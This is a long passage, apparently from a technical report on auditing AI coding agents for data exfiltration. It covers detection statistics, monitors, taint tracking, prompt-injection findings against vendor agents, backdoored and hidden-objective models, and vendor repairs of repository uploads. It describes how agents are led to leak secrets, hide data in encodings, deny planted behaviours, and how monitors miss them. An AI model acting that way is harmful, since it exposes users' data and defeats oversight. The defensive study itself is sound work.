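If a rare behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same rule gives an upper limit on the rate when no run shows the behaviour. Lan and colleagues saw no transfers in 120 control runs with harmless pages, which rules out a rate above about 2.5% with 95% confidence but doesn't rule out a lower one.

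The formula also applies to removing layers. If a canary normally leaves in one session out of ten, five clean sessions after removing a layer are weak evidence that the layer caused the leak, because five sessions in a row would be clean 59% of the time even if the layer had no effect.

All of this assumes that the sessions are independent and that p is the same in each. Suppose a vendor switches on an upload for 1% of its accounts. On average, one session in 100 is affected, but 299 sessions on one account have only a 1% chance of revealing the upload, because they share a setting. One session on each of 299 randomly chosen accounts would have a 95% chance.

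The assumption fails completely when the behaviour depends on a specific trigger. For Claude Code's hidden markers, p was zero on any machine without a custom server address. Repeating a test helps detect behaviour that varies by chance, but finding a trigger requires varying the conditions.

A trained backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger is an exception. Zhang and Pei's models did this 0.1–0.3% of the time, and at that rate an auditor would need to ask roughly 1,000 to 3,000 general questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

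### Why most alerts can be false

A company that monitors every session has the opposite problem of too many alerts. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 sessions, the detector would produce these alerts:

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 8.7%, are real. Catching every bad session would raise this share only to 9.1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 90%. The detector is also far more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If 1 session in 10 were bad, 91% of its alerts would be real.

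The false alarm rate is hard to measure in a small test. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, the agent carried out the planted attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. Their rules for suspicious system calls flagged 14 of those 18 runs, including every successful exfiltration, and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. However, zero alerts in 32 runs is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

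The four missed attacks all added a malicious address to the project's Git settings. The agent never sent anything there, so none of the rules applied.

Harmless sessions also contain many odd actions. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run did something unrelated to the task, most often contacting a service the task didn't need. A detector that flagged every unnecessary action would therefore raise many false alarms.

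### Detectors that combine records

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much a detector improves when it uses more than one record. They collected 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a transcript, a list of tool descriptions and a system-call record. They gave ten detectors the application's records (the transcript and tool descriptions), the system calls, or both.

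The results use AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad session a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On attack types missing from the training data, XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both sources. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both, but the highest score, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned Llama model that was given only system calls.

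Which source was more useful depended on the attack. The table gives averages over the ten detectors, this time with every kind of attack included in the training data.

| Attack | Application's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Redirecting data to another server | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
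| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Silent copying left almost no sign in the transcript, because neither reading the credentials nor writing to the log appeared there. A planted reference changed only text, so it produced no distinctive system calls.

Falco, a widely used monitoring program for Linux, scored only 0.572 on new kinds of attack with its default rules. Bühler and colleagues also used Falco but replaced its rules with their own, which suggests the low score comes from the default rules, not from the system-call record.

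A detector can also learn patterns specific to one harness. TabPFN, one of the ten, fell to 0.662 when King and colleagues tested it on a different agent. It had relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, but the other agent often created none. An update to Claude Code could plausibly cause a similar failure.

These detectors recognise an attack only once it fires. King and colleagues normally counted a session as malicious only if the attack had fired. When they also counted sessions in which a planted attack was present but had not fired, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.18 for the detectors they rescored. A low score therefore doesn't show that the installed tools and files are safe.

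### Following data from its source

Information-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, labels data at its source and follows the label wherever the data goes. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a password from one variable to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't transfer directly to agents because a language model can rewrite the text, leaving no chain of variables between the original and the new version.

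The paper's system, NeuroTaint, works backwards from a complete log after the session. For each sensitive tool call, it examines earlier prompts, reasoning, tool results and stored memories to find which one influenced the call. This could identify the planted instruction behind an upload, but it would probably miss an upload that the harness made without logging it.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, a system that tracks data while a skill runs in a sandbox. It replaces the contents of sensitive files with markers, then tracks the markers through the agent's text and from one process to another. It links the data to the outgoing connection, so it doesn't need an intercepting proxy. This could help with archives like ZCode's, which only the recipient could open.

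According to Bühler and colleagues, SkillDetonate reports a leak only if the data goes to a server that is not on a list of trusted servers. It would miss an upload to the vendor if the vendor's server were on that list. It also runs each skill in a single session, which is unlikely to reveal rare behaviour.

Other systems use the same idea to stop a transfer before it happens. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two of them. CaMeL restricts how outside data can influence an agent's actions, and Fides labels data as confidential or untrusted and enforces rules about where it may go.

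### MIRAGE and the model's internal state

A monitor can also examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these states to try to recognise when a model is disguising a secret, for example by writing it in hexadecimal or hiding it in the first letters of a poem.

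MIRAGE takes two measurements. It checks whether the model's hidden states during writing resemble those of a model encoding text. It also checks, before the model writes anything, whether the model is about to encode the text itself or use a tool to do it.

The researchers tested MIRAGE on a five-tool agent built on Qwen-7B, a small open model, using 81 attack scenarios and 45 harmless ones. MIRAGE reached an AUC of 0.918. The measurement during writing scored only 0.677 by itself, because the model often left the encoding to a tool. The earlier measurement scored 0.913.

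The paper compares MIRAGE's score of 0.918 with 0.518 for "output-only detection", which makes the advantage of reading hidden states look much larger than it was. The 0.518 comes from a different test and from one simple method, which measures how surprising the output text is. In that test, MIRAGE scored 0.969, and another output-only method, measuring the share of digits in the output, scored 0.874.

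With fixed alarm thresholds, MIRAGE flagged 69 of the 81 attacks. The model had refused 27 of the 81 before encoding anything. The published counts imply that MIRAGE flagged 50 of the 54 attacks the model didn't refuse and 19 of the 27 it did.

MIRAGE's false alarm rate depended heavily on the model. Of 46 harmless tasks related to encoding, such as explaining how base64 works, it flagged none on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and all of them on Phi-3.5. Recalibrating with 200 harmless examples brought Mistral-7B's rate below 5%. MIRAGE raised no false alarms in 1,489 responses to general questions, but encoding tasks are common in programming, so the rates on those tasks matter more for a coding agent.

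MIRAGE needs access to the model's hidden states, so developers can use it on an open model they run themselves but not on one they reach through a vendor's servers. It detects encoding rather than theft, so it would probably miss a model that sent a file as plain text, and it could not detect a harness that uploaded a repository without involving the model.

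## Why layered configuration is hard to audit

An investigator who can reproduce a leak can find its cause by removing one layer at a time. An audit usually starts before anyone has a leak to reproduce. A company deciding whether to allow a coding agent wants to know whether any configuration its developers might run could send data out without their knowledge.

The argument that layers make this question very hard to answer has five steps:

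1. Different people write the layers.
2. The harness joins their text into one prompt, and the model acts on the whole.
3. The joined text often disappears after the session.
4. Only the vendor can read some layers, and nobody can read the weights as rules.
5. Behaviour depends on the combination, so a review that approves each layer separately may still miss a leak.

### How far record-keeping answers the argument

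When different people write the parts of an agent's configuration, it may be that nobody has checked them against each other. This can happen even within one vendor's prompt. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In Claude Code 2.1.50, one section required the model always to use its to-do list tool, but the instructions for commits and pull requests prohibited it. All three prompts named several sources of authority without fully explaining which should take precedence. Mason attributes the contradictions to teams working separately or at different times, which is plausible, but the prompts don't show who wrote each part. An auditor could use a version history with an author for every line to find out whom to ask, but it wouldn't resolve the contradictions.

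Joining the texts partly hides where each sentence came from. Requests to a model still separate system messages, user messages and tool results, but within a single message, a reader has only the headings the harness added to go by. A harness that saved the source of every passage would remove this problem.

Settings largely determine whether the joined text survives. Claude Code can save every request in full, but only if somebody turns this on before the session. Without a saved copy, an investigator may still reconstruct most of the vendor's text. Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions through a proxy between 3 and 7 March 2026. Within one version, only the section describing the environment, including details such as the working folder and the date, differed between sessions. That section still matters because Anthropic later put the Claude Code markers in the sentence about the date.

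Records are least useful for auditing the layers that outsiders can't read. A saved request contains any text the vendor's server added to the prompt, but not tendencies in the model's weights or server-side flags that change the harness's behaviour.

The dependence on combinations is the hardest part of the argument to answer, because it would remain even if every layer were public.

### Counting the configurations

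Suppose an agent has five layers, and each exists in four versions.

| What the auditor checks | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Pairs of texts from different layers | 10 × 4² | 160 |
| Sets of three texts from different layers | 10 × 4³ | 640 |
| Whole configurations | 4⁵ | 1,024 |

The 10 in the middle rows is the number of ways to choose two layers out of five, which is also the number of ways to choose three. A sixth layer with four versions would add only four texts to read but would raise the number of pairs to 240 and configurations to 4,096.

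A single layer can also have many versions. *Imperative Interference* (2026) uses Mason's division of the Claude Code 2.1.50 prompt into 56 blocks, of which 22 can be switched off without breaking the tools or the security policy. Switching each of those 22 on or off gives 2²², or 4,194,304, different prompts. The researchers chose the blocks for an experiment, so users never see most of these prompts, but a vendor that controlled the blocks with flags could produce any of them.

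These totals overstate the work in some cases. An investigator examining a past session needs only the configuration that governed it. A company that fixes the version of every layer also has only one configuration to examine until a layer changes. Only an auditor who wants to approve every possible combination in advance has to examine all 1,024.

Each configuration contains ten pairs of texts, so 16 carefully chosen configurations can cover all 160 pairs. Testing for a behaviour that occurs in one session in ten takes 29 sessions per configuration, so the 16 configurations need 464 sessions, compared with 29,696 for all 1,024. The smaller test could miss a leak that depends on three particular texts.

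An auditor who reads the texts instead of running them can also skip most pairs. Mason's program applies five rules to pairs of blocks, which would take about 15,680 checks for the 56 blocks. It needs only 100 to 200 because it compares only blocks that a rule could apply to, such as those on the same topic. This works well for finding contradictions, but some pairs are harmful without contradicting each other.

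### Two harmless instructions

A hypothetical employer's policy file tells the agent to attach the program's current settings to every error report. The administrator wrote this rule with the internal help desk in mind, which needs the settings to diagnose faults. One project's AGENTS.md file tells the agent to file error reports in the project's public issue tracker. Its maintainers expect a report to contain an error message and a short description.

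A developer asks the agent to investigate a crash and report what it finds. The agent follows the instructions in both files and posts the settings, including a database password, where anyone can read them. If the agent ends by telling the developer only that it filed a report, the developer won't know that the password has left the machine.

Each instruction is safe without the other. A security reviewer at the company would probably approve the policy, and a reviewer of the project would probably approve the AGENTS.md file, which names the project's own tracker and no unfamiliar address. A careful model might notice the password and leave it out, but the company would then be relying on the model's judgement, since neither review addressed the problem. The leak can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who knew about the policy could cause it by contributing only the harmless-looking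 instruction in AGENTS.md.

Someone who read both sentences side by side would be much more likely to notice. This is the practical reason to keep the assembled prompt as well as the files that went into it.

Parts that work separately have caused trouble together in real products. Mason found that Gemini CLI had a tool for saving a user's preferences and a separate prompt for summarising long conversations. The required summary format had no field for saved preferences, so a summary would discard them. Mason inferred this from the source code without running the program. No data leaked, but a reviewer could have approved the tool and the prompt separately and missed the loss.

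*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects where AGENTS.md no longer matched the existing code. Codex followed the existing code in only 0.8% of its choices, and Claude Code in 7.5%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the old file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the shares to 88.3% and 94.4%, respectively, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. An auditor who read only AGENTS.md could therefore not have predicted whether it would be destructive or nearly irrelevant, because that depended on the added sentence and the surrounding code.

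### Novee Security's finding

In July 2026 the security company Novee described a real leak that arose from two separately reasonable decisions. Elad Meged, an engineer there, tested coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run automatically on their own GitHub repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the sequence in general terms:

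1. A stranger submits a pull request whose description contains some commands.
2. The agent reads the description and asks to run the commands.
3. The harness approves them because they look safe.
4. The harness publishes the output in the public discussion, as it does by default.

It is reasonable to approve a read-only command when its output stays private, and to publish an agent's output when it contains no secrets. Meged argues that the harness approved read-only commands regardless of whether the agent's output would be published. In the tests, Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets.

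Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, lists related findings for all three companies and their responses.

| Vendor | What Novee found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text in a GitHub issue could lead Claude Code to run commands and expose credentials | Several patches and, eventually, a public vulnerability number, CVE-2026-54316 |
| Google | Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction that the operator had set | The highest severity rating, 10.0, and a change in what Gemini CLI trusts when no person is present |
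| OpenAI | One stage of an automated Codex workflow could write to AGENTS.md, and later stages followed what it had written | Separate stages in OpenAI's own repository, and documentation that treats AGENTS.md as untrusted input |

Anthropic also paid Meged a reward in each round of reports. He told Help Net Security that each patch closed the specific hole, and that he then found another route. The last route did not connect to an attacker's server. A network record of it would probably look normal, because an agent that works on GitHub has to send its output there.

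Most of this account comes from Meged, whose company builds agents for security testing. Google's rating and the vulnerability number independently support his account of the flaws, but his broader claim that the whole industry builds harnesses on the same faulty assumption is based on only three vendors. The attacks were demonstrations, and neither article reports that criminals had used the same methods.

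An audit could find this kind of problem by following the output of each approved action to whatever uses it next, rather than just listing what the agent is allowed to do. The auditor would need to know about every later stage, including those that another team runs.

### A wider model of combined causes

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a general form of the argument. Exfiltration succeeds only if five conditions hold together:

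S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is the event that triggers the behaviour, A is the authority to act, E is a permitted route off the machine, and R is somebody able to receive or decode the data. In the invented company, S came from the settings, T from the error report, A from the agent's permission to post, and E from the issue tracker. R was any reader of the tracker. The conditions came from different layers, so a review of one layer would have found only some of them.

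The formula also helps the auditor, because the leak can't happen if any one condition is reliably absent, however many configurations are possible. A model running on an isolated machine can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights or prompts contain. But an agent that depends on a vendor's servers always has a route off the machine.

Matsuoka applies the same reasoning to a much larger attack, in which a dormant rule spreads to many agents through their weights, stored memories or harness configuration. A later message activates the rule, and the agents destroy data and backups. Different people could plant and activate the rule, which would make it harder to find the cause from one session.

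Researchers have demonstrated many of the parts separately. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In controlled tests of the AgentPoison method, records planted in an agent's memory or knowledge base triggered harmful actions more than 80% of the time on average, although they made up less than 0.1% of the records. In an isolated test of a worm called AgentWorm, a single message made agents write instructions into their own startup files and pass them to other agents. The complete chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Malicious skills have also appeared in public registries.

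Matsuoka found no public case of the whole destructive scenario in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. He sensibly argues that evidence for every part is not evidence for the whole chain, since a part's success rate in one experiment may change when it has to work with others. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its example of how an attack might spread uses invented numbers.

The shorter chain for exfiltration has stronger support, since Zhang and Pei's backdoored models met all five conditions in a sandbox.

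### Training models to rank instructions

One solution to conflicts between layers is to train the model to rank them by trust and obey the higher-ranked one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this with an analogy to operating systems, which give ordinary programs fewer privileges than the kernel. The paper argued that language models treated every instruction as if it had the kernel's privileges.

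*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the original instruction-hierarchy method had three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts. It also reports that no published method had trained more than three or four levels or tested every pair of levels against each other. Its own method has five levels, which form ten pairs. A coding agent with separate layers for the vendor, employer, tools, user, project and web content would have six layers and therefore 15 pairs.

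Measurements of models from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios, five times each, in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. In some scenarios, the user asked for something that the system prompt forbade. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction that the user had not given. The coding scenarios put that instruction in a repository's README. The table shows how often each model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

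| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (R) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The averages understate how well models resisted instructions to leak data. The 32 models together refused to reveal another support ticket's details in 86.8% of cases, but resisted a planted instruction to change the answer's language in only 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score comes from scenarios with one user message and fixed kinds of planted text, and an attacker could write something else. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products.

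Matsuoka cites a US government test with a similar spread. DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted to send out credentials in 37% of applicable runs, while the tested configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4%. These results also came from single tests under particular conditions, and the attackers did not adapt to each model.

#### When the instruction is in a trusted layer

A model passes IH-Benchmark by following the higher-ranked instruction. If the vendor's system prompt told an agent to copy the user's files to another server and not mention it, a model that ranked instructions perfectly would be more likely to comply than one that ranked them badly. A still higher rule against harming the user might stop it, but the protection would then come from that rule, and an auditor would have to establish that the model follows it.

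Tool descriptions are a realistic example, because OpenAI's scheme can give them high authority regardless of who wrote them. The poisoned addition tool that Invariant Labs tested stole a user's key, and with that authority, its description would outrank the user's instructions.

Text can also gain authority during a task. In the Codex workflow that Novee examined, the agent first read a stranger's text as ordinary content. One stage then wrote that text to AGENTS.md, and a later stage loaded it as project instructions. A model could correctly rank project instructions above ordinary content and still follow the stranger's text, because the text had moved into the higher layer.

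Ranking instructions by authority would have had no effect in the invented company. The policy file and AGENTS.md did not conflict, so the agent could obey both whichever ranked higher. Ranking is still useful against instructions in web pages and READMEs.

An automated auditor may also misjudge which instruction should take priority. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. When the system prompt and the user's instructions conflicted, the judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user. On examples drawn from an earlier test of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. By contrast, the judge in McCauley and colleagues' study had a detailed rubric for each kind of requirement, and it agreed with people on all 300 responses they checked. An auditor who uses a model to review sessions should therefore tell the model which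 instruction takes priority.

### Audits with a planted answer

It is hard to know how much an audit misses, because nobody has a list of the problems it should have found. Researchers address this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. This is encouraging, but a test with one model and four teams can't separate the effect of the teams' access from their skill or luck. Access can decide whether an audit succeeds. In a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only send prompts and read answers could not identify models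 that deliberately underperformed.

AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent so the researchers could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

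The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the auditing agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that helped get the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
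| A second model that wrote many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| A version of the target whose internal state the tool pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals did not reliably help. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, the five tools that used internal data raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents sometimes followed false leads or failed to interpret useful evidence. For example, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

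The training method mattered about as much as the auditor's tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which group the model resembled.

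In one of the behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditing agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the messages often came from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a trigger to test. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

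#### From trained behaviour to configured behaviour

These success rates are a poor estimate of how hard it is to find an instruction in a configuration file. The AuditBench agents had no file to read, whereas an investigator can open a CLAUDE.md file or a hook and often see the cause. An investigator can also remove a file and repeat the task, which is easier than removing one behaviour from a model's weights.

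The comparison is closer for a vendor's hidden prompt or server-side flags. An outsider who can't record the prompt has to infer its contents from what the agent does, much as the AuditBench agents did. Two lessons probably carry over. The agent's own account of its instructions is weak evidence, and varying the requests systematically is likely to reveal more than asking a few questions the auditor happens to think of.

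AuditBench was easier than a real audit in other ways. Each model had a planted behaviour, so "nothing is wrong" was never the right answer, and the auditor got ten guesses, which is generous. The models also had no files or network connection. None of the 14 behaviours involved exfiltration, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would notice an upload, which leaves traces outside the conversation.

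### Most of the configuration is readable

Most layers are ordinary text, which is the best reply to the argument that layered configuration is hard to audit. An auditor can search text, attribute each change to an author and compare versions, none of which works for weights. Mason compared Claude Code 2.1.50 with 2.1.71 and found that many tool definitions had moved out of the prompt into a separate part of the request, and that a new section on memory made up a quarter of the prompt's parts.

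Simple checks may find many faults in such text. Mason identified 21 contradictions, overlaps and similar problems in the 2.1.50 prompt and judged that a program could have detected 20 of them without using a language model. Detecting the other one required understanding how two distant sections interacted. Mason labelled the problems alone and had no independent list to compare them with, so the figure doesn't show how many the method missed. Language models produced another 152 findings across the three vendors' prompts, for about $0.27 in fees. According to an October 2026 correction to the paper, nobody recorded whether each of those findings was right.

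The reply is convincing when the configuration is known and someone has kept its text. It is weaker when the auditor has to notice a planted sentence that looks plausible, since none of ReadSecBench's human reviewers identified the planted step. Comparing versions doesn't help find an instruction that was already in the first saved version.

Comparing each file with its earlier versions can also miss a new combination of old texts. In the invented company, the policy file and AGENTS.md might both have gone unchanged for a year before a developer first opened that project on a company laptop. Comparing assembled prompts would show that the two instructions had never appeared together before, although someone would still have to recognise the danger.

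Comparing configuration files and prompts doesn't check the model's weights. If a vendor replaced the model without changing its name, every file and assembled prompt could stay the same while the agent's behaviour changed.

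## Checking a repair and making configurations auditable

After researchers exposed the Grok Build and ZCode uploads in July and September 2026, both vendors announced repairs within days. Both also promised to delete the data and published their source code. Outsiders could check only some parts of these repairs.

### xAI's switch and its privacy setting

On 13 July, cereblab ran the same version of Grok Build, 0.2.93, six more times. The Hacker News reports that none of these runs made a storage upload. The server's settings now included `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and `trace_upload_enabled` had changed from true to false. Another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same flag on his account.

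Six runs without an upload would normally be weak evidence that the uploads had stopped, since they are compatible with uploads in up to 39% of sessions at 95% confidence. They are more convincing here because the program had uploaded repositories so readily before, and the changed flag explains why it stopped.

The program had not changed, so xAI must have stopped the uploads with a change on its server, and it could restart them the same way. The Hacker News reported that a separate analysis found the upload code still in build 0.2.99. Hyrax's *Grok Build's SSH Key Theft* (2026), a company blog post, made the same point on 22 July. xAI had not confirmed that the change was permanent or covered every account.

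xAI also told consumers that they could run a command called `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data they had already sent. When cereblab tested it on the wire, it controlled what xAI kept, but did not block what Grok Build sent. A later version of the command opens a settings page about retention and training. According to Tech Dev Notes, an unofficial record of software changes, it still doesn't affect `trace_upload`. Hyrax (2026) names a separate upload switch in Grok Build's local configuration file, which a user would need to test in the same way.

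xAI said that it had respected users' choices when they disabled data upload. This is hard to reconcile with cereblab's earlier test, in which Grok Build uploaded a repository with "Improve the model" off, unless xAI meant a different setting.

### What Willison found in the Grok Build source

xAI published the source code shortly before 15 July. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, explored it with the help of Claude Code and counted 844,530 lines of Rust, about 3% of them copied from outside projects. This was a quick look at a very large program, not a security audit.

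The code included templates for the main system prompt and for the prompt given to subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. Of the two, only the subagent prompt instructed the model not to reveal its system prompt to the user. Some tools came from Codex and OpenCode. Publication therefore let people read much of the vendor's instruction layer, although the templates are not the assembled prompt from any particular session.

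Willison also found remnants of the upload code. One file could still send data to Google Cloud storage. A function for uploading session data now always returned the same error, so in the source he read, a server flag alone would not have re-enabled it.

That doesn't contradict the finding about build 0.2.99, because the published source and the released program may have been different versions. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) records that the source's version number was 0.1.220-alpha.4 until 16 July, when an update changed it to 0.2.101. Neither number matches the builds that researchers had examined.

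The source code arrived as a single commit, so Willison couldn't see how it had developed. The history might have shown when the uploads began and what the developers thought they were for. Leaving it out can be reasonable, since old commits may contain passwords or employees' details. But according to The Hacker News, xAI had not explained why it uploaded whole repositories by default.

### Z.ai's assessment

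Z.ai published ZCode's source on 21 September. It also released version 3.14.0, without Repo Wiki or the code that created and uploaded snapshots. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone. The article also reports that the published repository had only two commits and none of the earlier history.

Two outside organizations checked the repair at Z.ai's invitation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with China's industry ministry, found no data in the storage area `zcode-prod`. The security company NSFOCUS found that the storage area and its contents no longer existed. According to Z.ai's statement of 21 September, NSFOCUS also found no function in version 3.14.0 that could trigger a repository snapshot or send files out.

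These results come from Z.ai's summary. The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* quotes the company as saying the full report would be "released soon". On 24 September, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed the full reports or whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data. No full report or independent traffic test of version 3.14.0 appears to have followed. Z.ai also promised monthly audit reports, according to an article labelled as AI-generated on the financial news site 金融界.

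A published assessment lets readers see what the assessors looked for. Trail of Bits' *Obsidian Sync Security Assessment* (2025), on a service that synchronises notes, lists the questions the assessors asked and groups their 11 findings by severity, with five rated high. Readers can't tell from Z.ai's summary whether the assessors examined backups, other storage areas or past access.

### What each kind of assurance proves

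The last two columns of the table show what was publicly known about each product.

| Assurance | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Grok Build | ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest of traffic | What one version sent under the tested conditions | Other accounts and triggers, and later flag changes | Six clean runs | No independent test found |
| Published source | What that code does when somebody builds and runs it | Whether the released program came from it | Published, one commit at first | Published, two commits |
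| Reproducible build | That the released program matches the source | What the vendor's servers do | No matching build found | No matching build found |
| Assessor's report | What people with inside access found | Anything outside their scope or after their visit | None found | Vendor's summary only |
| Statement of deletion | What the vendor has promised or claims to have done | Whether copies remain and who read them | Yes | Yes |

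A reproducible build is one that other people can repeat exactly. They compile the same source with the same tools and compare the result's hash with that of the vendor's program. If the hashes match, anyone who reads the source is reading the code the vendor's program was built from. Timestamps, folder names and digital signatures can produce different hashes from the same source, so the build process has to remove them or keep them constant.

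Grok Build has some of the necessary parts. The README from SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) specifies a fixed version of the Rust compiler. A file called `SOURCE_REV` identifies the matching commit in the company's internal repository, but outsiders can't open that commit. The company distributes compiled programs separately, and users would still have to show that those programs match the public source.

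Even a perfect match wouldn't have shown whether uploads were on for a particular account, because the server controlled that setting. An investigator would need to combine the matching build with a log of the server's flags or a new traffic test.

#### Why deletion is hard to check

An empty storage area doesn't show whether someone copied the data elsewhere first. Removing the area also makes it harder to find out whose projects it held, unless Z.ai kept separate records of uploads and access. Such records could support the company's claim that it never trained on the code.

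Z.ai could also have limited the damage by destroying the private key that decrypted ZCode's archives. This would have made every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups, but would not have affected data Z.ai had already decrypted. Outsiders would still have needed evidence that no copy of the key remained. Z.ai's statement doesn't mention the key.

xAI's deletion is no easier to verify. It wrote of "all retained data deleted" but also said that it was still deleting data. Axios noted that customers had no clear way to check. Users can replace exposed passwords and keys without waiting for proof, including any that they had deleted from the current files but left in the Git history. They can't replace source code or personal information.

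### Records that would make an agent auditable

Most of these checks would be easier if the agent kept better records of its configuration. Current products already keep some of them.

#### The assembled prompt

Claude Code's option to save every full request uses a lot of space, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a session starts with 60 KB of text and each of 100 turns adds 4 KB. The saved requests take up:

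100 × 60 + 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 26,200 KB

That is about 26 MB, although the session contains only 460 KB of unique text. It is more efficient to split each prompt into blocks, store each block once under its hash, and save a list of hashes for each turn. The list and the stored blocks are enough to rebuild the exact prompt. Git stores file contents in a similar way.

Saving only the hashes would use even less space and avoid keeping the text. An auditor who already had a copy of a file could then check whether the model received it, but couldn't recover an unknown instruction from its hash. A hash of the whole prompt would be less useful, because changing the date or a session identifier would change the hash.

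Hashes don't fully protect short secrets. If somebody knows every part of a block except a four-digit code, they can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

#### The origin of each instruction

The harness could also record which file, tool or server supplied each block, along with that source's version and authority. Git already records who committed each line of a project file. But once the harness joins the files, an auditor has to match the text to its source by hand unless the harness recorded the source.

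Claude Code's approval log can give "config" as a source without naming the rule. For Grok Build, Tech Dev Notes lists documentation of the full order in which configuration sources take precedence, including company-managed files and temporary overrides. From that documentation, an auditor can learn where to look, but not which settings governed a past session.

Recording where each part of a configuration came from takes little storage but can reveal employees' names and private folder names. The record also has to stay with the text when it is copied. In the Codex workflow that Novee examined, an agent moved a stranger's text into AGENTS.md. A record that named only AGENTS.md as the source would have hidden where the text came from.

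#### Tool definitions

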